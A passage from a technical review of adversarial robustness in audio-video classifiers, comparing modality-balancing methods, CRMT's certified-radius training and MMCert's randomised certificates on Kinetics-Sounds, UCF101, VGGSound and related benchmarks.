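$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(\phi(x), c_k))}{\sum_{k'}\exp(-d(\phi(x), c_{k'}))}, \qquad L_{\text{PCE}} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

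In PMR, the ratio $\rho$ compares the two modalities' probabilities for the true class, as in OGM. When modality 0 leads, the extra loss for modality 1 has a coefficient of $\rho - 1$, capped at 1. During the first few epochs, PMR also encourages uncertain predictions from the leading modality, which slows its learning while the other catches up. These calculations need only the encoders' features, so PMR works with many fusion designs.

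OGM, PMR and Gradient Blending all use signals computed on clean data. OGM and PMR push towards a ratio of 1, where both modalities are equally confident in the right answer, and Gradient Blending is based on progress on held-out clips. None of them measures how far a small change in the input could move a margin. They may still lower the Lipschitz constants or even out the indicators, but they aren't designed to.

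### Results under adversarial attack

Yang and colleagues used each method to train models with ResNet18 encoders on three datasets, then ran PGD on both inputs at once with a shared $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Kinetics-Sounds: clean | Attacked | UCF101: clean | Attacked | VGGSound: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.3 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 5.6 |
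| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 34.4 | 78.4 | 20.5 | 52.9 | 17.4 |
| OGM | 65.1 | 27.0 | 74.3 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 6.9 |
| PMR | 68.9 | 33.1 | 74.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 | 5.9 |

The balancing methods never lower clean accuracy, but robust accuracy rises on two datasets and falls on the third. Gradient Blending gains 7.6 points under attack on Kinetics-Sounds and 11.8 on VGGSound but loses 22.6 on UCF101, where it improves clean accuracy by 4.2 points. PMR also gains robust accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds and loses it on UCF101. OGM changes little except on UCF101, where it loses 5.4 points. The methods that helped most on Kinetics-Sounds did the most harm on UCF101, which suggests that stronger interventions have larger effects in either direction, though three methods are too few to establish this.

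The UCF101 model takes the middle video frame and ten frames of optical flow, and its encoders were pretrained. Balancing may have caused the losses by giving more influence to a sensitive input, as in the second half of the radius table. Alternatively, the extra training may have made both encoders more sensitive, which would shorten every radius without changing which input is more vulnerable. Attacking the frame and the flow separately would distinguish these explanations, but the paper compares methods under single-modality attacks only on Kinetics-Sounds.

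The UCF101 baseline was also unusually hard to beat. Two methods meant to improve robustness fell below it. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, scored 19.2%, and Tian and Xu's method scored 24.3%. Adversarial training reached 59.8%. So whatever lowered robustness on UCF101 isn't specific to balancing.

Testing only with FGM, a one-step attack, would greatly understate how much less robust Gradient Blending is than joint training. On UCF101, Gradient Blending scored 43.2% under FGM and joint training scored 50.6%, a gap of 7.4 points, compared with 22.6 points under PGD.

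Even where balancing helps, it is much less effective than adversarial training, which scored 50.7% on Kinetics-Sounds and 40.9% on VGGSound under the same joint attack. Some of the gains may also depend on the implementation. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, PMR's clean accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds was 65.01%, almost the same as the 64.97% of plain concatenation, while Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 4.6 points. The robustness gain may vary in the same way.

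### Whether the weak point moved on Kinetics-Sounds

On this dataset, Yang and colleagues also ran their single-modality attacks, at twice the joint budget, and their missing-input tests on the balanced models. In a separate test, they added Gaussian noise to both inputs.

| Method | Clean | PGD on video | PGD on audio | Video missing | Audio missing | Gaussian noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
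| Joint training | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 52.5 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 65.6 | 15.7 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
| OGM | 65.1 | 62.4 | 11.6 | 46.3 | 20.7 | 52.7 |
| PMR | 68.9 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 48.4 | 31.5 | 48.0 |

Audio remained the more vulnerable modality under every method. Gradient Blending raised worst single-modality accuracy from 11.0% to 15.7%, PMR to 15.2% and OGM to 11.6%, but the accuracy gap between the two attacks stayed at about 50 points in all four models. The audio attack also lowered accuracy slightly more in the balanced models (by 53.5 to 54.7 points) than in the joint-training baseline (53.3 points). Most of the robustness gain therefore seems to come from higher clean accuracy carrying over to the attacked clips.

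Based on the bound, a method that increases the lead without changing the ratio of the indicators would produce the pattern in the table. This may explain the results for these three methods, but it remains a guess because the paper's heat maps of the indicators don't cover them.

Any-modality accuracy also improved, at least for PMR. The separate accuracies again limit it to 8.3–11.0% for joint training, 8.9–11.6% for OGM, 10.9–15.7% for Gradient Blending, and 11.2–15.2% for PMR. PMR's whole range is above joint training's, and Gradient Blending's nearly is. So on Kinetics-Sounds, PMR and Gradient Blending probably improved the worst case a little, but none of the three methods made video the more vulnerable input.

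### Why noise and missing inputs are different tests

The methods rank differently in the last two columns of the table than they do under attack. With the audio missing, Gradient Blending scored 43.0%, almost double the 23.0% of joint training. It did make the model less dependent on audio, but an attack on the audio still lowered the model's score to 15.7%.

Two further methods on Kinetics-Sounds show the same split. The method Yang and colleagues call UME-MMA is an ensemble of single-modality networks with an adaptation step for missing inputs, while RMTL trains on the full task and each modality's own task together. UME-MMA did much better than RMTL with the audio missing (46.7% against 29.9%) but worse under the joint PGD attack (31.3% against 34.5%). Choosing between them by removing inputs would therefore have favored the method that is easier to attack.

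Random noise can also reverse the ranking. Gradient Blending and PMR both did better than joint training under PGD, but under Gaussian noise on both inputs they scored 6.3 and 4.5 points below joint training, respectively.

Random noise is a weak substitute for an attack when the input has many dimensions. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of a linear score's gradient changes the score by $\epsilon$ times the length of the gradient. A random perturbation of the same length is almost at right angles to the gradient, and for an input of $n$ numbers it typically changes the score by only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much. With 150,000 pixel values, this is about 1/390. Researchers therefore use far more noise, and their tests measure whether the encoder can still recognise a visibly degraded input, whereas the safe radius depends on how much the score changes in the steepest direction.

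### Balancing methods since 2025

Several recent balancing papers claim robustness, mostly on evidence from noise or missing inputs. *Multimodal Negative Learning*, whose safe-radius bound resembles that of Yang and colleagues, is the most explicit about the theory. It argues against making a weak modality imitate a strong one. In its tests of such imitation, the video branch began to misclassify clips that it had classified correctly and the audio branch had misclassified.

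The proposed remedy is to let the strong modality teach the weak one only about the wrong classes. The extra loss is

$$L_{\text{MNL}} = -\sum_{k \neq y} P_k^{\text{strong}} \log P_k^{\text{weak}}$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that a modality gives to class $k$. For each clip, the strong modality is the one with both the higher probability for the true class and the larger lead over its nearest rival. If different modalities meet the two conditions, the formula adds no term for that clip. Training begins with ordinary cross-entropy losses on the fused prediction and on each modality's own prediction, and the new term joins them once both modalities have stabilised.

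Suppose the audio is strong and gives probabilities of 0.70 to chopping wood, the true class, 0.25 to hammering and 0.05 to tap dancing. If we consider only the video's own cross-entropy loss and the new term with a weight of 1, the best video prediction is 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. This prediction nearly rules out tap dancing but keeps some probability on hammering. Cross-entropy alone would push the probability of the true class towards 1, so the formula by itself does not enlarge the weak modality's margin without limit. The larger margins that the paper reports on validation clips must come from better generalisation.

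Larger margins make a model more robust only if the Lipschitz constants do not grow as well. Multiplying both modalities' scores by ten, for example, makes the margins and the constants ten times larger, so the radius does not change. The method measures the margins but not the constants, so in theory it has the same limitation as OGM and PMR.

Its main experiments corrupt half of the modalities, adding Gaussian or salt noise to images, background noise to audio, and blanks to text. On CREMA-D with static late fusion, the method raised accuracy from 68.04% to 73.71% without noise and from 52.39% to 57.26% at the highest level of Gaussian noise. On CMU-MOSEI, with three modalities, it raised accuracy from 45.80% to 55.09% at the highest noise level. These gains, averaged over five random seeds, are useful against corruption, but the experiments don't test the worst case that the bound describes.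 The paper lists generalisation bounds under adversarial settings as future work.

*Multimodal Negative Learning* reports smaller gains from its new loss when the fusion rule set its own weights for each clip. It explains that such rules reduce the influence of the weaker modality while the loss enlarges that modality's margin, so the two work against each other. This agrees with the radius formula, in which a margin matters only in proportion to its weight.

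Xu and colleagues, who favour the modalities that contribute most, claim better results "under various attack strategies" in their abstract, but their robustness tables use Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. On MVSA-Single, a sentiment task with images and text, their model scored 69.75% under heavy salt-and-pepper noise, against 61.04% for EAU, the best earlier method. Under heavy Gaussian noise, the lead was only 1.7 points. On indoor scenes with colour and depth images, the lead under heavy noise was 1.8 points for salt-and-pepper and 0.2 for Gaussian.

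Shi and colleagues explicitly aim for equal contributions, which the radius rules do not require. After each epoch, they rank the modalities by how far each falls short of its target contribution. In the next epoch, they train the modalities one after another, starting with the weakest, and pass a memory of earlier features to the stronger ones. They claim robustness when an input is missing, the one test where equal contributions are a sensible target. Against an attacker, the same target would help a model like the one in the first half of the radius table and harm one like that in the second half.

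VARMAT, by Zhang and colleagues, reduces sensitivity directly. During adversarial training it penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to each modality's features, so the most sensitive modality receives the largest correction. This penalty is much closer to the vulnerability indicator than any measure of clean accuracy is. Zhang and colleagues test VARMAT with adversarial attacks, but these act on encoded features, so the results cannot be compared with those for Gradient Blending, OGM and PMR.

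## How does Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training work, and what does it gain?

*Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training* (CRMT), designed by Yang and colleagues, first enlarges the margins of the weaker modality, then chooses modality weights that increase the safe radius. Unlike Gradient Blending, OGM and PMR, it accounts for the sensitivity of the margins.

### Why the original radius is hard to train on

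Training a network directly to increase each clip's safe radius is difficult because the classifier weights $W$ affect two quantities in the radius formula at once. The integration factor is the length of the difference $W_y - W_j$ between the rows for two classes, and the unimodal margin depends on the direction of that difference. Changing $W$ to enlarge the video's margin will usually alter its integration factor too. Each row is also compared with the row for every other class, so with 31 classes, changing one row affects 30 margins and 30 factors. Yang and colleagues conclude that the goals for margins and factors can conflict, and that training on the formula directly would not reliably raise the radius.

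The cost of the pairwise Lipschitz constants is a second obstacle.

### Orthonormal class vectors and separate weights

CRMT replaces the classifier with one that splits the two roles. In each modality, every class $k$ has a vector $\tilde W_k^{(m)}$ of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other classes. A separate number $a_k^{(m)}$ sets how much modality $m$ counts for class $k$. The modality's own score for a class is

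$$s_k^{(m)} = \tilde W_k^{(m)}\phi^{(m)}(x^{(m)})$$

and the fused score is

$$\tilde h_k(x) = a_k^{(1)} s_k^{(1)} + a_k^{(2)} s_k^{(2)} + \tilde b_k$$

The right angles require at least as many features as classes. A ResNet18 outputs 512 features, enough even for the 309 classes of VGGSound.

Because the class vectors have a fixed length, they can no longer give one modality more influence. By Pythagoras' theorem, the vector that separates class $y$ from class $j$ in modality $m$ has length $\sqrt{(a_y^{(m)})^2 + (a_j^{(m)})^2}$, so the weights alone determine the integration factor. The weights also affect the margin, however, because unequal weights for the two classes tilt the boundary between them. Yang and colleagues avoid this by redefining the margin without the weights, as $s_y^{(m)} - s_k^{(m)}$. With these class vectors, that difference is always $\sqrt 2$ times the distance from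 the features to the unweighted boundary.

The Lipschitz constants now belong to single classes. $\tilde\tau_k^{(m)}$ is the most that $s_k^{(m)}$ can change per unit of change in the input, so Kinetics-Sounds needs 31 constants per modality instead of 465. The proof of the new bound follows the old one, starting from a tie between the true class and a rival. It has one extra step, which limits the fall in the true class's score and the rise in the rival's score separately:

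$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{\sum_m \big(a_y^{(m)} s_y^{(m)} - a_j^{(m)} s_j^{(m)}\big) + \tilde b_y - \tilde b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_m \big(a_y^{(m)}\tilde\tau_y^{(m)} + a_j^{(m)}\tilde\tau_j^{(m)}\big)^2}}$$

The numerator is again the lead of the true class. The formula holds for weights that are not negative.

The extra step makes the guaranteed radius smaller. Suppose two scores can each change by up to 3 per unit of change in the input, but always rise and fall together by the same amount. No attack can then change the difference between them, yet the denominator is still 3 + 3 = 6. CRMT accepts the smaller radius because the resulting formula is easier to optimise.

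### The margin loss

The first of CRMT's two training steps targets the modality with the smallest margin. Yang and colleagues want to maximise the smallest difference $s_y^{(m)} - s_k^{(m)}$ over both modalities and all rival classes. A minimum is awkward for gradient descent, because only one modality and one rival would receive a gradient at a time, so they use a smooth approximation:

$$L_1 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\left(\sum_{m=1}^{2} \frac{\sum_{k\ne y}\exp(s_k^{(m)})}{\exp(s_y^{(m)})}\right)$$

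The fraction is large when modality $m$ cannot tell the true class from its rivals, so the weaker modality dominates the sum. Take three classes and let the audio score 3 for the true class while the video scores 1, with 0 for every rival in both. The fractions are 0.10 for audio and 0.74 for video. The gradient of $L_1$ divides between the two true-class scores in the same proportion, so the video receives 88% of it and the audio 12%. (One intermediate formula in the paper's appendix has the fraction upside down, which would favour the stronger modality, but the final loss is the right way up.)

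Unlike the shared error in late fusion, this gradient does not vanish once one modality has determined the answer, because the two shares always add up to 1, however confident the model becomes.

This also means that the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, and an encoder can enlarge them just by multiplying its features by a constant. As with *Multimodal Negative Learning*, such scaling leaves the safe radius unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether larger margins improve robustness.

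### The two steps

Step 1 trains all the parameters, including the encoders, class vectors and weights $a$, on the cross-entropy loss plus $\rho L_1$, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the margin loss $L_1$. Step 2 freezes the encoders and class vectors and updates only $a$, using gradient descent to increase the average safe radius over the training clips. On Kinetics-Sounds, this step adjusts only 62 numbers, one per class in each modality.

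A small example shows what Step 2 can do. In one clip, the audio scores 3 for the true class and 1 for the rival, and each score can change by up to 2 per unit of change in the input. The video scores 2 and 1, and each of its scores can change by up to 0.5. There is no bias term, each modality has the same weight for both classes, and the bounds are exact.

| Weights (audio, video) | Radius, joint attack | Radius, audio alone | Radius, video alone |
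|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 and 8 | 1.12 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Step 2 would move towards the last row because its loss uses the joint radius. Video would then replace audio as the weak point. The worst single-modality radius would rise from 0.75 to 1.25, but weights of 1 and 4 would raise it to 1.50. The objective in Step 2 therefore prioritises defence against an attacker who can spread a shared budget across both inputs over defence against one who picks a single input.

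Because the objective averages over clips, it can also improve while robust accuracy falls. If the radii of two clips change from 0.3 and 2.0 to 0.2 and 2.5, the average rises from 1.15 to 1.35, but an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can now break the first clip, which was safe before. Step 2 may therefore increase the radii of clips that were never at risk.

### Gains under a joint attack

Yang and colleagues added CRMT to ordinary joint training, Mixup, and multimodal adversarial training (MMAT), which perturbs both inputs during training. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean clips and under joint PGD with a shared $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. All models use ResNet18 encoders.

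| Training | Kinetics-Sounds: clean | Attacked | UCF101: clean | Attacked | VGGSound: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.3 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 5.6 |
| Joint training + CRMT | 75.8 | 46.8 | 78.9 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 12.4 |
| Mixup | 66.9 | 32.7 | 71.7 | 19.2 | 50.7 | 13.5 |
| Mixup + CRMT | 74.4 | 49.1 | 76.9 | 19.1 | 53.7 | 18.4 |
| MMAT | 65.6 | 50.7 | 72.8 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
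| MMAT + CRMT | 76.2 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 41.4 |

The gains vary widely across datasets. Adding CRMT to joint training raises robust accuracy by 20 points on Kinetics-Sounds, 6.8 on VGGSound and 0.2 on UCF101. Adding it to MMAT raises robust accuracy by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds, 0.5 on VGGSound and 0.4 on UCF101. The 0.5-point gain on VGGSound is about 70 of 13,954 test clips. Each accuracy on a test set of that size has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and the table has no error bars, so neither of the two small gains over MMAT is good evidence of an effect.

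Clean accuracy improves much more consistently, by 2.9 to 11.5 points in all nine comparisons. On UCF101 and VGGSound, MMAT with CRMT correctly classifies about 3 more clips per hundred than MMAT alone when there is no attack, but it gets almost none of these extra clips right under attack.

UCF101 was also the dataset on which Gradient Blending, OGM, PMR and Mixup all lost robust accuracy. CRMT avoids that loss there and reaches slightly higher clean accuracy than Gradient Blending (78.9% against 78.4%). On UCF101, then, CRMT balances the modalities without making the model easier to attack, which is a smaller benefit than its results on Kinetics-Sounds suggest. On VGGSound, Gradient Blending is still more accurate under attack than joint training with CRMT (17.4% against 12.4%).

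CRMT does not replace adversarial training either. Under the joint attack, MMAT alone outperforms joint training with CRMT on all three datasets, by 3.9 points on Kinetics-Sounds, 16.5 on UCF101 and 28.5 on VGGSound. The case for CRMT as a robustness method therefore depends heavily on Kinetics-Sounds, the dataset whose strong preference for audio motivated the theory.

### Attacks on one modality

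On Kinetics-Sounds, Yang and colleagues also attacked each input separately with PGD at a budget of 1.0, and removed each input in turn.

| Training | Clean | PGD on video | PGD on audio | Video missing | Audio missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Joint training + CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| MMAT | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
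| MMAT + CRMT | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training raises accuracy under the audio attack, which is the more damaging attack in every row of the table, from 11.0% to 32.7% when combined with joint training and from 36.9% to 46.4% when combined with MMAT. Accuracy under the video attack rises too. With joint training, the gap in accuracy between the two attacks narrows from 50.6 to 35.5 points.

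With MMAT, the gap only narrows from 26.3 to 23.4 points. The audio attack lowers accuracy by 28.7 points without CRMT and 29.8 with it, so the higher clean accuracy is enough to explain the gain, as it was for Gradient Blending and PMR. CRMT does slightly better on the clips that the model classifies correctly when clean, of which 61% remain correct under the audio attack, compared with 56% without CRMT. The improvement is clearer for joint training, where CRMT reduces the loss from the audio attack from 53.3 to 43.1 points.

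CRMT increases the drop caused by the video attack from 2.7 to 7.6 points, or from 2.4 to 6.4 with MMAT. Some of the risk has moved to the video, as one would expect from a model that relies on it more, but not enough to create a new weak point.

Any-modality accuracy also improves. The separate accuracies limit it to 25.1–32.7% for joint training with CRMT, compared with 8.3–11.0% without. For MMAT, the ranges are 40.0–46.4% with CRMT and 34.5–36.9% without. The ranges don't overlap for either method, so the improvement against these PGD attacks holds regardless of which clips each attack succeeds on.

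The largest change is in the last column, where accuracy with the audio missing rises from 23.0% for the jointly trained model to 59.1% with CRMT. The CRMT model loses more accuracy without the video (19.8 points) than without the audio (16.7), so by the removal test its preferred modality is now video. With MMAT the difference is larger, at 21.5 points against 13.6. Yet PGD on the audio still does far more harm than PGD on the video. The removal test would therefore identify the wrong input to defend in both CRMT models, although in the ordinary jointly trained model the preferred modality was also the easier one to attack.

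### Which parts of CRMT do the work

The ablation uses UCF101 and compares joint training with four versions of the method: the new classifier alone, Step 1 alone, Step 2 alone, and both steps. Each step improves robustness, mostly against larger perturbations, and the two together do best, but the new classifier alone does not help. UCF101 is an odd choice because the full method gains only 0.2 points there under PGD at a budget of 0.5, and the benefit appears only under stronger attacks.

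Yang and colleagues also compare the ratio of the two vulnerability indicators for each pair of classes. Changing the classifier moves the imbalance to different pairs without reducing it. Step 2 alone helps only slightly, which they attribute to the neglected encoder's features being too poor for any choice of weights to make much use of them. Step 1 evens out the indicators more, and both steps together do so most. This fits the radius formula, in which the best weights can use a modality's own radius but can't increase it.

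Training can also repeat the two steps. Yang and colleagues report that extra rounds improved robustness on UCF101 but that one round was already adequate. In that experiment, the model scored 46.6% after four rounds under a one-step FGM attack of size 0.4. In the main comparison, the model scored 51.5% after one round under a larger attack of size 0.5, so the two experiments probably used different settings, and it is hard to tell how much the extra rounds help.

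### Other networks and a third modality

The gain also depends on the network. The table shows accuracy under joint PGD.

| Model | Data | Without CRMT | With CRMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 for both inputs | Kinetics-Sounds | 28.6 | 47.5 |
| ResNet18 for video, transformer for audio | Kinetics-Sounds | 21.0 | 27.1 |
| Intermediate fusion with a transfer module | Kinetics-Sounds | 32.1 | 33.6 |
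| Transformer pretrained on ImageNet | Kinetics-Sounds | 8.7 | 20.8 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | VGGSound | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| Late fusion of three inputs, trained from scratch | UCF101 | 39.6 | 43.1 |

For the transformer trained from scratch, Yang and colleagues used only Step 1, because the bound behind Step 2 does not cover such models. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under an audio attack and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under a video attack. Intermediate fusion also gained little, which suggests that CRMT works best when the streams are kept separate. The pretrained transformer gained 12 points, but it started so low that it is still the weakest model in the table.

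The intermediate-fusion model is another case where a missing-input test is misleading about robustness to attack. With CRMT, its accuracy without audio rose from 20.3% to 31.7%, but its accuracy under attack rose by only 1.5 points.

CRMT barely helped on Food101, where the model relies extremely heavily on text. Accuracy without the text rose from 5.0% to 7.6%, accuracy under an attack on the image rose from 72.8% to 73.1%, and accuracy without the image fell from 78.3% to 77.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the very large difference in performance between the two modalities. The photographs may carry too little usable information for a loss on the image encoder to help, at least with this training set-up.

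The three inputs in the last row of the table are a colour frame, optical flow, and the difference between successive colour frames. CRMT raised clean accuracy from 44.9% to 56.4% and robust accuracy by 3.5 points. The experiment did not include single-input attacks, so it cannot show whether a third modality spreads the weakness out or adds another place to attack. Pretraining the encoders affected robustness much more than CRMT did, and lowered it. The pretrained three-input model with CRMT scored 85.1% on clean clips but only 26.2% under PGD, compared with 56.4% and 43.1% when trained from scratch. The pretrained two-input model with CRMT scored 43.3% under PGD. If the attack budgets were the same, which is likely, adding the third input made the pretrained model easier to attack.

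### What "certifiable" means here

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set can change the prediction for a given input. The usual summary is *certified accuracy*, which *MMCert* defines as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. Robust accuracy under PGD overstates a model's security if the attack misses a perturbation that would succeed, whereas certified accuracy can only understate it.

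CRMT has a theorem for certifying robustness but no demonstrated certificates for its trained models. The bound gives a valid radius only if each $\tilde\tau_k^{(m)}$ is an upper limit on how fast the score can change, which depends on the whole encoder. The rows of the new classifier have length 1, but nothing restricts the slope of the ResNet18 beneath them. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they compute the constants for Step 2 or for the heat maps of vulnerability indicators, so the radii could be valid but very small, or larger but unproven.

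Step 2 can still be useful in either case. If the estimates are wrong by the same factor for every class and both modalities, every radius changes by the same factor, and the best weights stay the same. Unequal errors can distort the weights. For example, if the estimates were ten times too large for video and twice too large for audio, Step 2 would give video too little weight.

The paper's tables report accuracy under particular attacks, noise or missing inputs. The paper gives no certified accuracy for CRMT. The closest result is a plot of the share of clips that should withstand single-modality perturbations of each size, but it covers only the jointly trained baseline and also depends on the estimated constants.

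Networks with Lipschitz certificates are harder to train. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that robustness requires a larger network and more data than ordinary training, but strict limits on the Lipschitz constant make the extra capacity hard to use. CRMT avoids this difficulty by leaving its encoders unconstrained, but this also makes it hard to see how it could certify a useful radius on clips of real video. It would be more accurate to describe CRMT as "trained towards a certified bound" than as "certifiable".

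### How hard the attacks were

Without certificates, the evidence for CRMT depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it. Besides FGM and PGD, Yang and colleagues tried three others on Kinetics-Sounds: Gaussian noise, missing pixels, and an attack that shifts the joint features instead of the prediction. CRMT helped against all three. Under the feature attack, it raised accuracy from 34.0% to 55.6% for joint training and from 58.8% to 68.9% for MMAT. All four figures are higher than the same models' accuracy under PGD, so the feature attack was weaker and does not bring the estimates closer to the true worst case.

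An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *MMCert* cites several studies in which such attacks broke most defences that had no proof of robustness, with adversarial training as the exception. Yang and colleagues did not test CRMT against an adaptive attack or a gradient-free one, and the margin loss is a specific reason to do so. $L_1$ keeps increasing the lead of the true class, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes extremely small when that lead is large. PGD usually follows this gradient, so rounding errors could distort its direction. An attack on the lead itself, which is the difference between two scores, wouldn't have this problem.

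This is possible but has not been demonstrated. The combination of MMAT with CRMT is less exposed to it because the model was trained against attacks on itself. A better attack would be most informative on Kinetics-Sounds, where the rise from 26.8% to 46.8% is the strongest claim for CRMT alone. More one-step attacks would not help, as the FGM results on UCF101 show. Tripling the attack size from 1.0 to 3.0 lowered accuracy only from 39.2% to 36.3%, which more likely reflects the limits of a single step than real protection.

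### MMCert: a guarantee from random samples

*MMCert* does produce certificates for multimodal models, by a different route that needs no Lipschitz constant. It treats each modality as a list of basic elements, such as pixels, image frames or audio frames. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. From the $n_i$ elements of modality $i$, draw $k_i$ at random and discard the rest, independently for each modality.
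2. Give the remaining elements to an ordinary multimodal model and record the predicted class.
3. Repeat this many times (100 in the experiments) and output the class with the most votes.

The base model has to handle inputs that are mostly missing, so its developers train it on inputs that keep only a random 5% or less of their elements.

The guarantee follows from counting. An attacker who modifies $r_i$ elements of modality $i$ can influence only the random samples that contain at least one of them. The probability that a sample contains none is

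$$q = \prod_{i} \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a random sample yields the winning class and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. In the worst case, every affected sample switches from the winner to the runner-up, so $p_A$ falls by $1-q$ and $p_B$ rises by $1-q$. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the winner is therefore safe if

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-q)$$

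The true probabilities are unknown, so MMCert estimates a lower limit for $p_A$ and an upper limit for $p_B$ from the votes. Each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The emotion-recognition experiment uses RAVDESS, a dataset of recordings of actors speaking with different emotions. Each sample keeps 5 of a clip's 108 image frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker modifies 8 frames of each type, $q$ is 0.61 and the vote gap has to be at least 0.78. With seven emotions, even 100 votes that all agree can statistically establish a gap of only 0.83, so the vote has to be nearly unanimous. MMCert certified more than 40% of the test clips at this attack size.

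With 10 modified frames in each modality, the required gap is 0.93 and no vote can establish it, which explains why certified accuracy falls to zero there. Adding or deleting frames is less harmful than modifying them, because a modification amounts to a deletion plus an addition:

| Change to 10 image frames and 10 audio frames | Vote gap required | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Modify | 0.93 | 0% |
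| Add | 0.78 | Above 40% |
| Delete | 0.46 | Above 60% |

The comparison method, randomised ablation, pools the elements of both modalities and samples from the pool. To match MMCert's clean accuracy, it had to keep 3,000 elements, nearly all of them audio frames. Each audio frame then enters a sample three times as often, so $q$ drops to 0.54 with 8 frames modified in each modality. The required gap of 0.92 cannot be reached, so randomised ablation certified none of the clips.

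Much of MMCert's advantage therefore comes from choosing a separate $k_i$ for each modality. A second experiment used the KITTI Road dataset, where the task was to mark the drivable road from a colour image and a depth image of 375 by 1,242 pixels each. The attacker could modify up to 25 colour pixels and up to four times as many depth pixels. MMCert did better than randomised ablation on certified pixel accuracy and on two measures of overlap with the true road area, at every combination of attack budgets. When the attacker could change more of the depth image, keeping fewer depth pixels and more colour pixels in each sample worked better.

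Like CRMT's Step 2, this shifts influence away from the modality that is easier to attack. But MMCert's best split depends on which input the attacker can change more, and the defender has to guess this in advance.

### What the guarantees cover

The two methods protect against almost opposite kinds of attack. MMCert's guarantee holds when an attacker changes a few frames in any way, but not when a perturbation touches every frame. It therefore does not cover the PGD attacks in the CRMT experiments, which make small changes throughout the video and audio. The safe radius does not cover the complete replacement of a few frames, because that is a large change in $\ell_2$ length.

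MMCert's budgets also cover only short stretches of time. Eight image frames last about a quarter of a second, and eight audio frames last less than half a millisecond. By the counting formula, a unanimous vote of 100 could certify a clip against 10 modified image frames when the audio is clean, or 42 modified audio frames when the images are clean. Those 42 audio frames last about 2 milliseconds, so the guarantee falls far short of covering an attacker who overwrites one spoken syllable. Audio appears four times as robust as video when measured in frames, but more than a hundred times less robust when measured by duration.

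Any certificate for several modalities has to specify how the attacker may divide the changes between them. CRMT's bound limits the combined length of the changes to both inputs, while MMCert sets a separate limit for each. Single-modality guarantees are easier to combine than single-modality attack results. If one proof for a clip covers the audio budget and another covers the video budget, the clip is safe whichever of the two inputs the attacker changes. The share of such clips is a certified lower limit on any-modality accuracy, the accuracy when the attacker can choose which input to change for each clip. Separate accuracies under attack give only a range for this figure. The combined guarantee doesn't extend to joint attacks, because two changes that are harmless alone can reverse a decision together.

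A similar problem arises in models with one input. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* points out that a network with certified robustness against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations may have none against $\ell_2$ perturbations, and vice versa. It proposes training methods that aim for guarantees against several perturbation types at once, which it calls *union robustness*. Replacing perturbation types with modalities would give a certified version of CRMT's goal. However, the methods don't address fusion, so applying them to modalities would still require working out how the guarantee divides between encoders.

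### Later work on CRMT

Two papers from 2025 address the subject, but neither establishes how robust CRMT is. *Multimodal Negative Learning* builds on the safe radius from Yang and colleagues but leaves CRMT out of its main comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compare VARMAT with other forms of adversarial training but not with CRMT, and because they use feature-space attacks, their results can't be compared indirectly with CRMT's either.

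All the CRMT figures in the tables above therefore come from the group that proposed it. The most useful replication would keep the Kinetics-Sounds set-up, repeat training from several random starts, and attack the lead directly with many more steps and restarts. It would also replace the three-frame video encoder with a stronger one. The conflicting results on this dataset showed that a different video encoder can make video the easier input to attack, and CRMT has not yet been tested on such a model.

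## How should adversarial training divide its effort between modalities?

Adversarial training did better than CRMT alone under a joint attack, but its usual multimodal form perturbs every input at once and protects the inputs unequally. On Kinetics-Sounds, it left accuracy 26 points lower under the audio attack than under the video attack. Training could instead attack one modality at a time, concentrate on the most harmful attack, or shift the attack budget towards the weakest input. Each option is a different training objective and overlooks some kind of failure.

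### Four objectives

Let $\ell_m$ be the largest loss that an attack on modality $m$ alone can cause on a clip, and $\ell_{\text{joint}}$ the largest loss from an attack on all $M$ modalities. Each objective corresponds to one measure of robust accuracy.

| Objective | Quantity to minimise | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | $\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{joint}}]$ | Accuracy under the joint attack |
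| Average | $\mathbb{E}\big[\frac1M\sum_m \ell_m\big]$ | Mean of the single-modality accuracies |
| Worst modality overall | $\max_m \mathbb{E}[\ell_m]$ | Worst single-modality accuracy |
| Worst modality per example | $\mathbb{E}[\max_m \ell_m]$ | Any-modality accuracy |

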